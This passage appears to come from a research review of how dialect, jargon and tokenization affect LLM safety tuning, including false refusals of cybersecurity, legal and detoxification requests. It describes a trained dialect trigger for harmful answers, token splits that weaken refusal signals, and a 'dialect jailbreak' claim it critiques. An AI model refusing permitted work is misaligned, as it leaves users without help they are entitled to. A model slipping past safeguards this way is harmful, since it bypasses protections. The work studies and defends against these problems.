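In safety tuning, developers typically train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model must learn from these examples which features of a request call for a refusal. If almost all the examples are in SAE, the model might answer a harmful request in AAE that it would refuse in SAE. If the few AAE examples are mostly harmful, the model might instead refuse harmless requests in AAE. Knowing that the data is imbalanced is therefore not enough to predict which error will be more common.

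Whether a refusal carries over between dialects probably depends on how similarly the model represents the two versions of a request. Yang compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next, for African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) versions of a text. The hidden states became similar in the middle layers and diverged again near the output. But similar hidden states did not guarantee similar behavior. AAE problems had final hidden states closer to the SAE originals than misspelled or translated problems did, yet they reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, while the others reduced it by at most 1.2.

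*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) provides more direct evidence that tuning can help some speakers of English more than others. The study asked models to name a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses. Before tuning, Mistral 7B was right about 8% of the time for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers alike. The table shows how many percentage points it gained from fine-tuning on example conversations.

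| Tuned version | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Every group benefited, but the largest gap between groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Later tuning on preference judgments changed much less. The original model may have been too poor at the game to reveal a gap that already existed, and players in different countries may have given different kinds of hints. The game also does not involve refusals, so the result supports the idea that tuning transfers unevenly but does not show that safety tuning has the same problem.

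The contents of the tuning data seem to matter. Ryan and colleagues found that a supposedly English dataset used to tune the model Tülu 2 was about 13% non-English. Tülu 2 improved at answering questions in most of the languages tested, but got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in the data. Zephyr, whose tuning data was 99.9% English, got worse in six of nine languages. This suggests that even a modest number of examples in a dialect could help safety tuning carry over to it, although nobody in these studies tested that.

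A tuned model's style can also vary with dialect. Zhou and colleagues found that all seven models they tested wrote simpler explanations for AAE questions, scoring 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on a standard readability scale where higher means easier. The models might have been matching the tone of the question, but AAE speakers would still have received less detailed or less formal answers to the same questions.

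### Prejudice that survives human feedback

Tuning can change what a model writes about a group without changing how it judges the group's speech. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 models, all now old, a text in African American English or Standardized American English and measured which adjectives the models associated with its author. These prompts did not mention race. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans.

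For GPT-4, these were the five strongest associations:

| Question | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| About African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| About the author of an AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-3.5 showed the same split. Developers had trained both models with human feedback. The models described African Americans in positive terms, but the training had not removed their prejudice against African American English (AAE). In hypothetical decisions, the language models were also more likely to assign AAE speakers less prestigious jobs and to sentence them to death.

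Unusual spelling cannot explain the whole effect. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE separately, and every one produced negative stereotypes. One was the spelling "-in" for "-ing", which a tokenizer may split differently. Others were purely grammatical, such as omitting "is" or using "be" for habitual actions, and did not change the spelling of the remaining words. The researchers also found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from SAE adequately explained the results.

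A chatbot that associates African American English with aggression or suspicion could treat an ambiguous request in that dialect as malicious. Hofmann and colleagues found such associations but did not test refusals. Asking models only for their opinions about racial groups would not have revealed these associations.

### Models that "correct" AAE

More recent models still tend to favor SAE when they continue a user's text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers started with 17,479 tweets in AAE, used a Gemini model to write SAE versions, and then split each tweet into an opening and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, a model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

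All six models found the SAE continuation easier to predict, even after an AAE opening. This could partly reflect who wrote the text, since a language model's sentences are usually more predictable than a person's tweets. The models differed more when asked to choose the better continuation. After AAE openings, Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time.

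In all six models, grammatical constructions such as the double negative "ain't nobody" produced a stronger preference for SAE than the other features did. Most words in these constructions are common, so poor tokenizer coverage is again an unlikely explanation.

To reduce the preference, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs and requires no further training:

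1. They ran the model on 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE openings. At each layer, they subtracted the SAE hidden state from the AAE one, averaged the differences and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a dialect direction, *v*.
2. They looked for the layers with the most influence on the choice of dialect. To do this, they added noise to the AAE features in an opening, restored the original hidden state at one layer, and measured how far the model moved back toward the AAE continuation. They kept the four layers with the largest effect.
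3. At those layers, they replaced each hidden state *h* with *h* + β · *w* · *v*. The weight *w* is larger for more influential layers, and β sets the overall strength.

They compared steering with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, on 2,000 other pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Steering |
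|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the share by 18 to 24 points. After SAE openings, the rate at which the models chose the SAE continuation changed by no more than 3 points. The main side effect was a 19% rise in Phi-3's perplexity on SAE text, compared with less than 5% for the other models. Scores on general knowledge and math tests changed by at most 2.5 points.

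The exact percentages may not be reliable. Before steering, Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time in the full set of tweets but only 42.9% in this smaller set, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the examples. A human evaluation supports the overall result. Three AAE speakers, all members of the research team, compared continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They also rated the steered versions as exaggerated less often (5.1% compared with 35.2%).

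Tokenization could still be one source of the preference even though steering works without changing the tokenizer, because steering can offset a problem without removing its cause. The researchers did not measure refusals. Others have used activation steering to change refusal behavior, so a developer who adds a dialect direction to a chatbot would need to check that it still declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

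## Whether models refuse more or less when the prompt is in dialect or jargon

Researchers have measured how dialect affects refusals much less often than how it affects toxicity scores. Two studies from 2026 compare how often a chatbot refuses prompts in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English. In both, the chatbot refused AAE prompts more often, by about one to three percentage points. Statements about who the user is, and words or subjects associated with danger, often affected refusals more than dialect did.

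### Stated identity and dialect wording

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether chatbots treat people who state their identity differently from people whose wording only suggests it. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to write a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". The unfinished sentences came from BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings from Wikipedia.

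Each Wikipedia sentence came with six different instructions. Three were in SAE and began by saying that the user was a sales executive and a Black, White or Singaporean man. The other three didn't mention the user's identity. They were a plain SAE control, an AAE version that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and a Singlish version. The Wikipedia sentence was in SAE and stayed the same across all six.

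Qwen never refused, so the refusal results cover only Gemma, with 2,201 responses for each instruction.

| Instruction | Soft refusals | Policy refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, user says he is Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| SAE, user says he is White | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| SAE, user says he is Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| SAE, no stated identity (control) | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
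| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "dialect jailbreak" that reduces refusals to near zero. Their own control contradicts this for African American English (AAE). Compared with the instruction that mentions being Black, the refusal rate is 23.5 points lower with the AAE instruction and 24.4 points lower with the control. Leaving out the statement about the user therefore accounts for the entire drop. The AAE instruction drew 19 more refusals than the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

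The stronger claim comes from how the regression is set up. One variable marks every instruction without a stated identity as "implicit", including the control. This variable reportedly cuts the odds of a refusal by about 98%, but that figure describes the White profile, whose implicit version is the control and contains no dialect. When the regression compares only the three instructions without a stated identity, AAE is 0.6 points above SAE and Singlish is 3.5 points below it.

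Singlish seems to have reduced refusals, since a fall from 4.5% to 0.8% is unlikely to be chance. But leaving out the statement of identity accounts for about 14 points of the 18-percentage-point difference between the two Singaporean profiles, while the Singlish wording accounts for fewer than 4.

Each dialect also had only one instruction, so the results may depend on those particular sentences. The Singlish instruction uses "answer" where the control uses "response", and that small change could affect how Gemma treats an unfinished sentence. The AAE instruction contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", which looks like a typo rather than a feature of the dialect.

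### What the soft refusals were

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were policy refusals, meaning replies that it could not or would not help. The other 98% were soft refusals, such as requests for the full prompt or replies that it did not understand. These are reasonable responses to an unfinished sentence, so safety training may have contributed little to them.

Haq and Saldías argue that safety guardrails caused the soft refusals. Their evidence is that 706 of the sentences got a refusal with some instructions and an answer with others. This shows that the instruction affects whether a model refuses, but it doesn't show why. A personal introduction might lead Gemma to treat the fragment as an unfinished message instead of a sentence to complete. One of its answers to the Black profile ended with "Good luck with your sales work", which suggests that the introduction made it more conversational.

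Two people also reviewed 504 responses to check the keyword method. The method wrongly flagged none and missed two or three refusals, so the counts are probably accurate. But the reviewers counted any request for clarification as a refusal, and their check could not show what caused such a request.

If only policy refusals count, the study provides almost no evidence about the effect of dialect because it recorded so few: three for AAE, five for the control and two for Singlish.

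The comparison between stated races is more informative because the three instructions differ by a single word. Gemma failed to complete the task 28.9% of the time for users who said they were Black and 20.7% for those who said they were White. Whatever the cause, Black users would have to repeat themselves more often. Haq and Saldías note that some chatbots store personal details and add them to later conversations, so a user could face the higher failure rate without mentioning race again. However, the study could not measure how much of the overall effect comes from race, because no instruction mentioned the job alone.

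Haq and Saldías's study follows work by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, who placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions. By Haq and Saldías's account, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education, limited English or a home outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often. That study, too, changed what users said about themselves rather than the dialect of their questions.

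Haq and Saldías also measured how closely the answers matched Wikipedia and how negatively they portrayed people. Compared with the control, answers matched Wikipedia slightly less well for the AAE instruction (by 0.003 on a scale with a maximum of 1) and slightly better for the Singlish instruction (by 0.007). A classifier's probability of a negative portrayal was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish. These differences are too small to support their warning that dialect speakers get a much rawer version of the information. The prompts were harmless, so the study does not test whether dialect helps a harmful request get past a model's safety training.

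### Refusals before and after fairness tuning

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model had scored as AAE with 99.9% confidence, each paired with an SAE version written by a crowdworker. They asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

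GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused, but Llama 3.1 8B refused about 40% of the time. Kondapally and colleagues then tried to reduce Llama's bias with counterfactual fairness tuning, training it to give both versions of each tweet the scores it had originally given the Standard American English version.

| Llama 3.1 8B | AAE refused | SAE refused | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 42% | 39% | 3 points | 1.08 |
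| After tuning | 5.46% | 2.85% | 2.6 points | 1.92 |

The tuning reduced Llama's refusals of AAE tweets from 420 per 1,000 to about 55, but barely changed the gap between dialects in percentage points. For every 1,000 tweets in each dialect, Llama refused about 30 more in AAE than in SAE before the tuning and about 26 more afterward. AAE tweets went from being 8% more likely than SAE tweets to be refused to being almost twice as likely. Judging the tuning by that ratio alone would make a large improvement look like a failure.

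The later rates may also be imprecise. Kondapally and colleagues set aside 173 tweet pairs for testing. If the rates come from those pairs, they amount to about nine refusals of AAE prompts and five of SAE prompts, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The tuning probably reduced refusals because every training example had scores as the correct output. That would teach Llama to complete the rating task in any dialect, whether or not it became fairer. The results for fairness were mixed. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the tuning narrowed the difference between dialects for about half of the traits and widened it for others.

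Whether these were false refusals is also debatable. Llama usually cited policies against profiling or judging people, which is a defensible response to a request to rate how stupid or lazy a tweet is. A model that complies may do more harm. In side-by-side ratings, DeepSeek-V3 gave AAE tweets an average of 1.83 for articulation and SAE versions with the same meaning 3.31. Labeling the dialect of each tweet in these side-by-side comparisons made the differences larger for both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

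Llama refused 11% of the side-by-side prompts. Each prompt contained one tweet in AAE and one in SAE, so the refusal rates that Kondapally and colleagues report for the two dialects had to be equal.

### Dialect as a learned trigger

In December 2025, a researcher ran an informal experiment to test whether training could tie a model's behavior to dialect. The researcher asked Qwen2.5 14B a small set of questions, such as how to make a quick buck, in both Standard American English and African American English. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment, meaning roughly whether they were well-intentioned and safe. Before this training, the model scored almost the same in both dialects.

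The researcher then trained Qwen on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAE with harmful answers and half in SAE with sound ones. The model gave worse answers to AAE questions across the test set, including questions unrelated to medicine. Another version, trained on harmful medical advice in SAE alone, behaved somewhat better on most of the AAE questions than on the SAE ones.

The experiment is preliminary evidence that a model can learn to use dialect as a trigger, and that behavior learned in one dialect may only partly carry over to another. It covered only one family of models, used AAE test questions written by a chatbot, and did not count refusals. The training data was also deliberately extreme, and any link between dialect and harm would probably be much weaker in real safety tuning.

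### Security terms

Professional jargon can cause refusals when the same words describe both harmful and legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the prompts came from the defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

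The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. Tokenizers probably keep most of these words whole, because they are also common in ordinary English. The words' association with attacks is therefore a more likely cause of the higher refusal rate than poor tokenizer coverage.

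Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as semantically equivalent, but they did not write matched pairs, so students who used these terms may also have been asking for help with more sensitive tasks. Refusal rates by task ranged from zero for reading activity logs to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer harder to attack).

Refusals were easier to predict from embeddings, lists of numbers representing each prompt's meaning, than from the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorization. A classifier trained on embeddings had an AUC of 0.827, compared with 0.572 for one trained only on the presence of those terms or claims. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

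Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a prompt's overall similarity to harmful requests rather than to keywords. This is plausible, but the keyword score is low partly because the keywords are rare. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained one, so almost nine in ten refusals were to prompts without any. No classifier could have predicted those refusals from the keywords alone.

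Telling the models that the work was authorized seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. When Campbell and colleagues removed these phrases but kept the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This second comparison is better evidence because it largely rules out differences between tasks.

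They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack term and a claim of authorization, the highest in the study. The published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so this figure is very uncertain.

### Legal roles

A similar problem affects people who say they work in law. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep case files private. They used 1,000 prompts on subjects such as violence and crime from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but are not. They then added a sentence to the prompts saying the user was a defense lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court.

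The table shows the refusal rates without and with the supreme court sentence.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The increases were statistically significant for every model except Qwen3. The defense lawyer sentence also raised refusals in English, to between 11% and 15% for the first three models. Rewording the sentences changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

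Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Adding the supreme court sentence raised Llama's refusal rate on the English versions from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma and Qwen3 refused at most 0.5% of the paragraphs with or without it, so legal language about crime does not have to trigger refusals, even in small models.

The study changes the user's stated role by adding sentences before the request. Those sentences use common words and the request itself stays the same, so poor tokenizer coverage cannot explain the increase. The result is closer to Haq and Saldías's comparison of stated identities than to a test of professional vocabulary.

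One possible explanation is that people who try to bypass a model's safety training often claim to be experts, so models learn to refuse more often when a prompt includes such a claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest this for their authorization result, but it does not fit all of the legal results. Kucherenko and colleagues also tried a typical jailbreak that told the model to ignore its usual restrictions. The jailbreak raised Llama's refusals more than the legal sentences did, but Gemma and Apertus refused more after a polite claim to be a lawyer than after the jailbreak. Another possibility is that mentioning a court or a crime makes a borderline request seem more serious.

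### Requests to rewrite hate speech

A model can also refuse because a prompt contains harmful text, even when the user wants to make that text less harmful. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify abusive posts while keeping their meaning. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or added moral advice. On three English datasets, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%.

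To find out whether some subjects led to more refusals, they calculated a bias ratio for each category of people or beliefs that the posts mentioned:

bias ratio = category's share of refused posts ÷ category's share of all posts

Mentions of nationality were, on average, 1.63 times as common in refused posts as in all posts, the highest ratio of any category. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political beliefs, and 0.81 for gender and sex, the lowest. These figures do not separate the effect of the category from the severity of the abuse. The models tended to refuse posts that were more toxic, so nationality might have a high ratio partly because posts about it were more hateful.

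Im and colleagues also compared the number of tokens in refused posts with the number in all posts, using four models on the Davidson dataset. The distributions mostly overlapped. GPT-4o mini and the Gemma and Qwen models refused somewhat shorter posts, while Mixtral refused somewhat longer ones. Length alone is therefore a poor predictor of refusals, but fertility could still matter, because a short post whose words are split into many pieces can have as many tokens as a longer post whose words stay whole.

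The study did not measure dialect, although the Davidson dataset contains a disproportionate amount of African American English. Researchers could apply a dialect model to the same posts and compare refusal rates across dialects, as others have done with toxicity scores. They would have to control for swearing and toxicity, because the posts came from keyword searches.

Im and colleagues reduced GPT-4o mini's refusals on one dataset from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the posts into Chinese, detoxifying them and translating them back. The model already refused Chinese posts less often, perhaps because its safety training left it less able to recognize abuse in Chinese. The method could therefore let more harmful content through in other tasks. It would also tend to erase the post's dialect, which matters to someone who wants a less hostile version of their own words.

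### Why harmless requests resemble harmful ones

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for false refusals that applies to many of these cases. Training a model to refuse one prompt changes parameters that it also uses for other prompts, so the refusal carries over more to prompts that the model processes more similarly. A programmer's question about how to kill a process, for example, shares words with requests about killing people.

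They describe the effect of one training step with an equation from earlier work on how models learn:

Δ log π(*y* | *x*′) ≈ −η · *A*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is a harmful prompt in the training data, *y* is the refusal the model learns to give, and *x*′ is some other prompt. The left side is the change in the log probability that the model will answer *x*′ with *y*. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. *G* is the error that the model is correcting on *x*, and *A* accounts for its current prediction on *x*′. *K* measures how similar the model's gradients are for the two prompts. Learning to refuse *x* also makes the model more likely to refuse *x*′ when *K* is large, but hardly affects *x*′ when *K* is close to zero.

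Lu and colleagues applied the equation only to a response's first token, because that token largely determines whether the response becomes a refusal. They measured *K* while tuning a small Qwen model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The gradients for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that looked harmful stayed similar throughout tuning. Early in tuning, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

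Their remedy, contrastive refinement, separates the two kinds of prompt before the model learns to refuse:

1. They collected 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 500 that really are harmful.
2. They trained the model to move the hidden states of the two groups apart at a middle layer, while keeping the later layers fixed.
3. They then carried out ordinary safety tuning with a different set of harmful prompts.

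The table compares ordinary safety tuning with the same tuning after contrastive refinement.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |

Adding the 250 harmless prompts to ordinary safety tuning helped less. It raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5 7B answered from 34% to 53%, but did not help the other two models. This suggests that separating the groups first makes a difference. But the method also lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%.

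Lu and colleagues did not test dialect or tokenization, and either could change *K*. Yang found that the same problem produces quite different gradients in AAE and SAE, which suggests that refusals learned mostly from SAE prompts would carry over less to AAE requests, whether harmless or harmful. However, Yang measured gradients for predicting the problem itself, whereas *K* concerns the start of the response.

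### Newer models and natural dialect

Most of these refusal rates come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models can have much lower rates, at least on some subjects. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counted explicit refusals in the 3,600 answers that each of four models gave to open-ended questions. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused twice, neither time in Swahili or Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

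These results suggest that a gap between languages can nearly disappear as models improve. But the benchmark compares languages rather than dialects of English, and its medical questions are less likely to resemble harmful requests than questions about hacking or violence are. The benchmark also counts a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declines and gives no useful information, so it would miss most of the soft refusals that Haq and Saldías found.

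None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026 on requests that dialect speakers wrote themselves. Kondapally and colleagues used real AAE tweets, but had a model rate them rather than answer them as requests for help. Haq and Saldías put requests in dialect, but they wrote only one instruction per dialect, with help from a chatbot. Current refusal rates for AAE and Singlish speakers therefore remain uncertain for both harmful and harmless requests.

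## Whether the tokenizer is the cause

The most direct test of the tokenizer keeps the text the same and changes only the split. If the test counted refusals, the result would be:

effect of splitting = (*A*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>1</sub>) − (*A*<sub>2</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose a model refuses 8% of harmless requests in African American English (AAE) and 5% of matching requests in Standard American English (SAE) when the tokenizer splits the text as usual. When the tokenizer splits the same requests into single letters, the model refuses 12% of the AAE requests and 11% of the SAE requests. Both rates rise, but the gap falls from 3 points to 1, so the ordinary split would account for 2 of the 3 points.

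Researchers have run parts of this test and have also trained new models with different tokenizers, but they measured reasoning, word prediction and general knowledge rather than refusals of prompts written in dialect.

### Reading letter by letter

Yang gave nine tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the same reasoning problems in SAE and AAE. Each model received the problems twice, once with its ordinary tokens and once with every character as a separate token. Ordinarily "building" is one token and "buildin'" is three, but in the second condition both become strings of single characters, so "building" loses that advantage.

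If the ordinary split caused the accuracy gap between dialects, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. With nine models, the count would be statistically significant only if at least eight moved in the same direction, so the count alone could miss a modest effect. Yang also compared the sizes of the gaps and found no significant change.

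The models' uncertainty followed a similar pattern. Yang measured it as entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) · ln *p*(*v*)

where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. The AAE version of a problem had higher average entropy than the SAE version in 93.0% of pairs, with ordinary tokens and with single characters. The paper's introduction says that reading by character narrowed this gap, but the detailed results show it growing in some models and shrinking in others. The gap in entropy at the moment of answering stayed the same. Across 13,197 pairs, changes in the gap while reading the problem had no correlation with changes at the answer (*r* = 0.001).

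Yang then trained a simple classifier to identify a problem's dialect from the model's hidden state at the answer. It was right at least 99.0% of the time with ordinary tokens and between 86.4% and 99.6% with single characters. Yang takes this as evidence that the bias extends beyond the tokenizer. It is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because the two versions of a problem still contain different words and letters, so the hidden state could reveal the dialect even if the model handled both equally well.

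All nine models were trained on ordinary tokens, and models can partly undo an unusual split. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's first few layers combine the pieces of a word into something close to the representation it would have had as a single token. If a model rebuilds "building" well from its letters but "buildin'" badly, reading by character would reproduce a weakness that the tokenizer helped create during training. The test is therefore good evidence only about the effect of how text is split when the model is used.

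### Splitting one word at a time

Wolf and colleagues studied much smaller changes. They took 20 sentences and split a single token into two, as if "building" became "build" and "ing", while leaving everything else alone. For each of 526 possible splits, they measured how much harder it became for OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had not yet had any tuning, to predict a fixed continuation *y*:

Δ = ln *p*(*y* | ordinary split) − ln *p*(*y* | new split)

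The median change was 0.11 nats, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation easier to predict. But the largest change was 4.02 nats, which makes the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that made the continuation harder to predict, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total change.

The number of extra tokens therefore doesn't reliably predict how much damage they do. The two or so extra tokens in a 30-word AAE tweet might make almost no difference, but they could matter a lot if one of them falls on the most important word.

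The effect of splitting tokens also depends on the sentence. Wolf and colleagues made up to 20 successive random splits in each of 16 of the sentences, and the continuation became harder to predict in all of them. In nine sentences, each further split tended to increase the difficulty more than the one before, while in four it tended to increase it less. About 43% of the variation depended on the sentence, 36% was a rise common to all sentences, and 21% depended on which tokens they split.

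These numbers do not estimate the harm to dialect speakers, and Wolf and colleagues did not test any dialect. The model has probably seen "buildin'" broken into pieces in training, because that is the ordinary split for that spelling, but it has almost never seen "building" broken into pieces.

### The internal refusal signal

Some unusual splits of a harmful request also make a model less likely to refuse it, although the text is identical. To find out what changes inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. The probe used the hidden state at the end of each prompt to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained it only on ordinary splits, then applied it to other splits.

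| Split of the harmful prompts | Share the probe classified as harmful |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% |
| Random, with as many tokens as the splits that weaken refusals | 60.3% |
| Splits that weaken refusals | 31.7% |

Another probe identified which of six topics a harmful request was about. Under the splits that weaken refusals, its accuracy stayed above chance and was no lower than under equally fine random splits. The model therefore seems to have kept much of its information about the topic but lost the signal that normally leads to a refusal. When the researchers added that signal back to the hidden states, the refusals returned.

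The result for random splits is the most relevant to dialect, because nobody chose those splits as an attack. It suggests that fine splitting can weaken the refusal signal by accident. But if this happened with ordinary AAE text, chatbots should refuse AAE requests less often than SAE ones. The two studies that compared refusal rates found slightly more refusals for AAE, although they did not use harmful requests. So even if splitting affects refusals of dialect text, this mechanism is a poor explanation for the gap researchers have measured.

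### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues also tried to make models behave the same way however a tokenizer splits the prompt. Their method, consistency training, uses the model's own behavior as the target:

1. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and recorded its behavior on each prompt under the ordinary split.
2. They drew eight random splits of the same prompt, which had 3.62 times as many tokens on average.
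3. They trained another copy to treat those splits as the frozen copy had treated the ordinary one.

For each prompt, the training minimized

*L* = (*d*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>a</sub> + *d*<sub>b</sub>) ÷ 3

where *d*<sub>0</sub> is the difference between the two copies on the ordinary split, and *d*<sub>a</sub> and *d*<sub>b</sub> are the two largest differences among the eight random splits. The first term stops the model's normal behavior from drifting. Some versions of the method compare the copies' predictions for the next token, and others compare their hidden states.

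The researchers re-split only the prompts. A model that trains on randomly split responses has to predict the splits as well as the words. If a response had two equally likely splits, the lowest possible loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and this added loss would teach the model nothing about the answer. A model trained on heavily re-split responses also learned to produce non-canonical tokens, which made up 42% of its output tokens. With consistency training, the figure was below 0.1%.

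The table shows how OLMo 2 7B responded to 200 harmful prompts under splits that weaken refusals, and how often it refused 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Training | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Own responses, ordinary splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Re-split prompts and responses | 20.5% | 10.8% |
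| Re-split prompts with fixed answers | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, next-token probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, hidden states | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Consistency training removed most of the unsafe responses and left false refusals roughly unchanged. Training on the same re-split prompts with fixed answers made the model just as safe but more than tripled false refusals. The fixed answers to harmless prompts came from an existing dataset rather than from the model itself.

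The low rate of false refusals may not carry over to other models. On Llama 3.2 3B, every trained version refused more of the harmless prompts than the original did. Even on OLMo, the rate varied by a factor of two to three between training runs that differed only in random seed. Consistency training also reduced accuracy somewhat on general benchmarks, and the version that compares hidden states reduced it the most on the two smaller models. Fixed answers lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test by more than three times as much as any form of consistency training did.

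The mix of harmful and harmless training prompts mattered greatly. When Wolf and colleagues trained on harmless prompts alone, unsafe responses fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%, even though the training removed about three quarters of the distance between the hidden states for ordinary and re-split harmful prompts. Making the hidden states more similar was therefore not enough to make behavior similar. Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than a third of ordinary instructions. For the same reason, a developer who wanted safety tuning to carry over to AAE would probably need both harmful and harmless AAE examples.

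Consistency training might help with dialect spellings. The trained models gave unsafe responses to at most 1% of harmful prompts that contained random misspellings, although they were never trained on misspelled text. Respellings such as "doin" are regular, so they should be easier to handle than random errors. But the training pulls a model toward its own behavior on the ordinary split, so it would preserve any bias against AAE in that behavior.

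### Small models with different tokenizers

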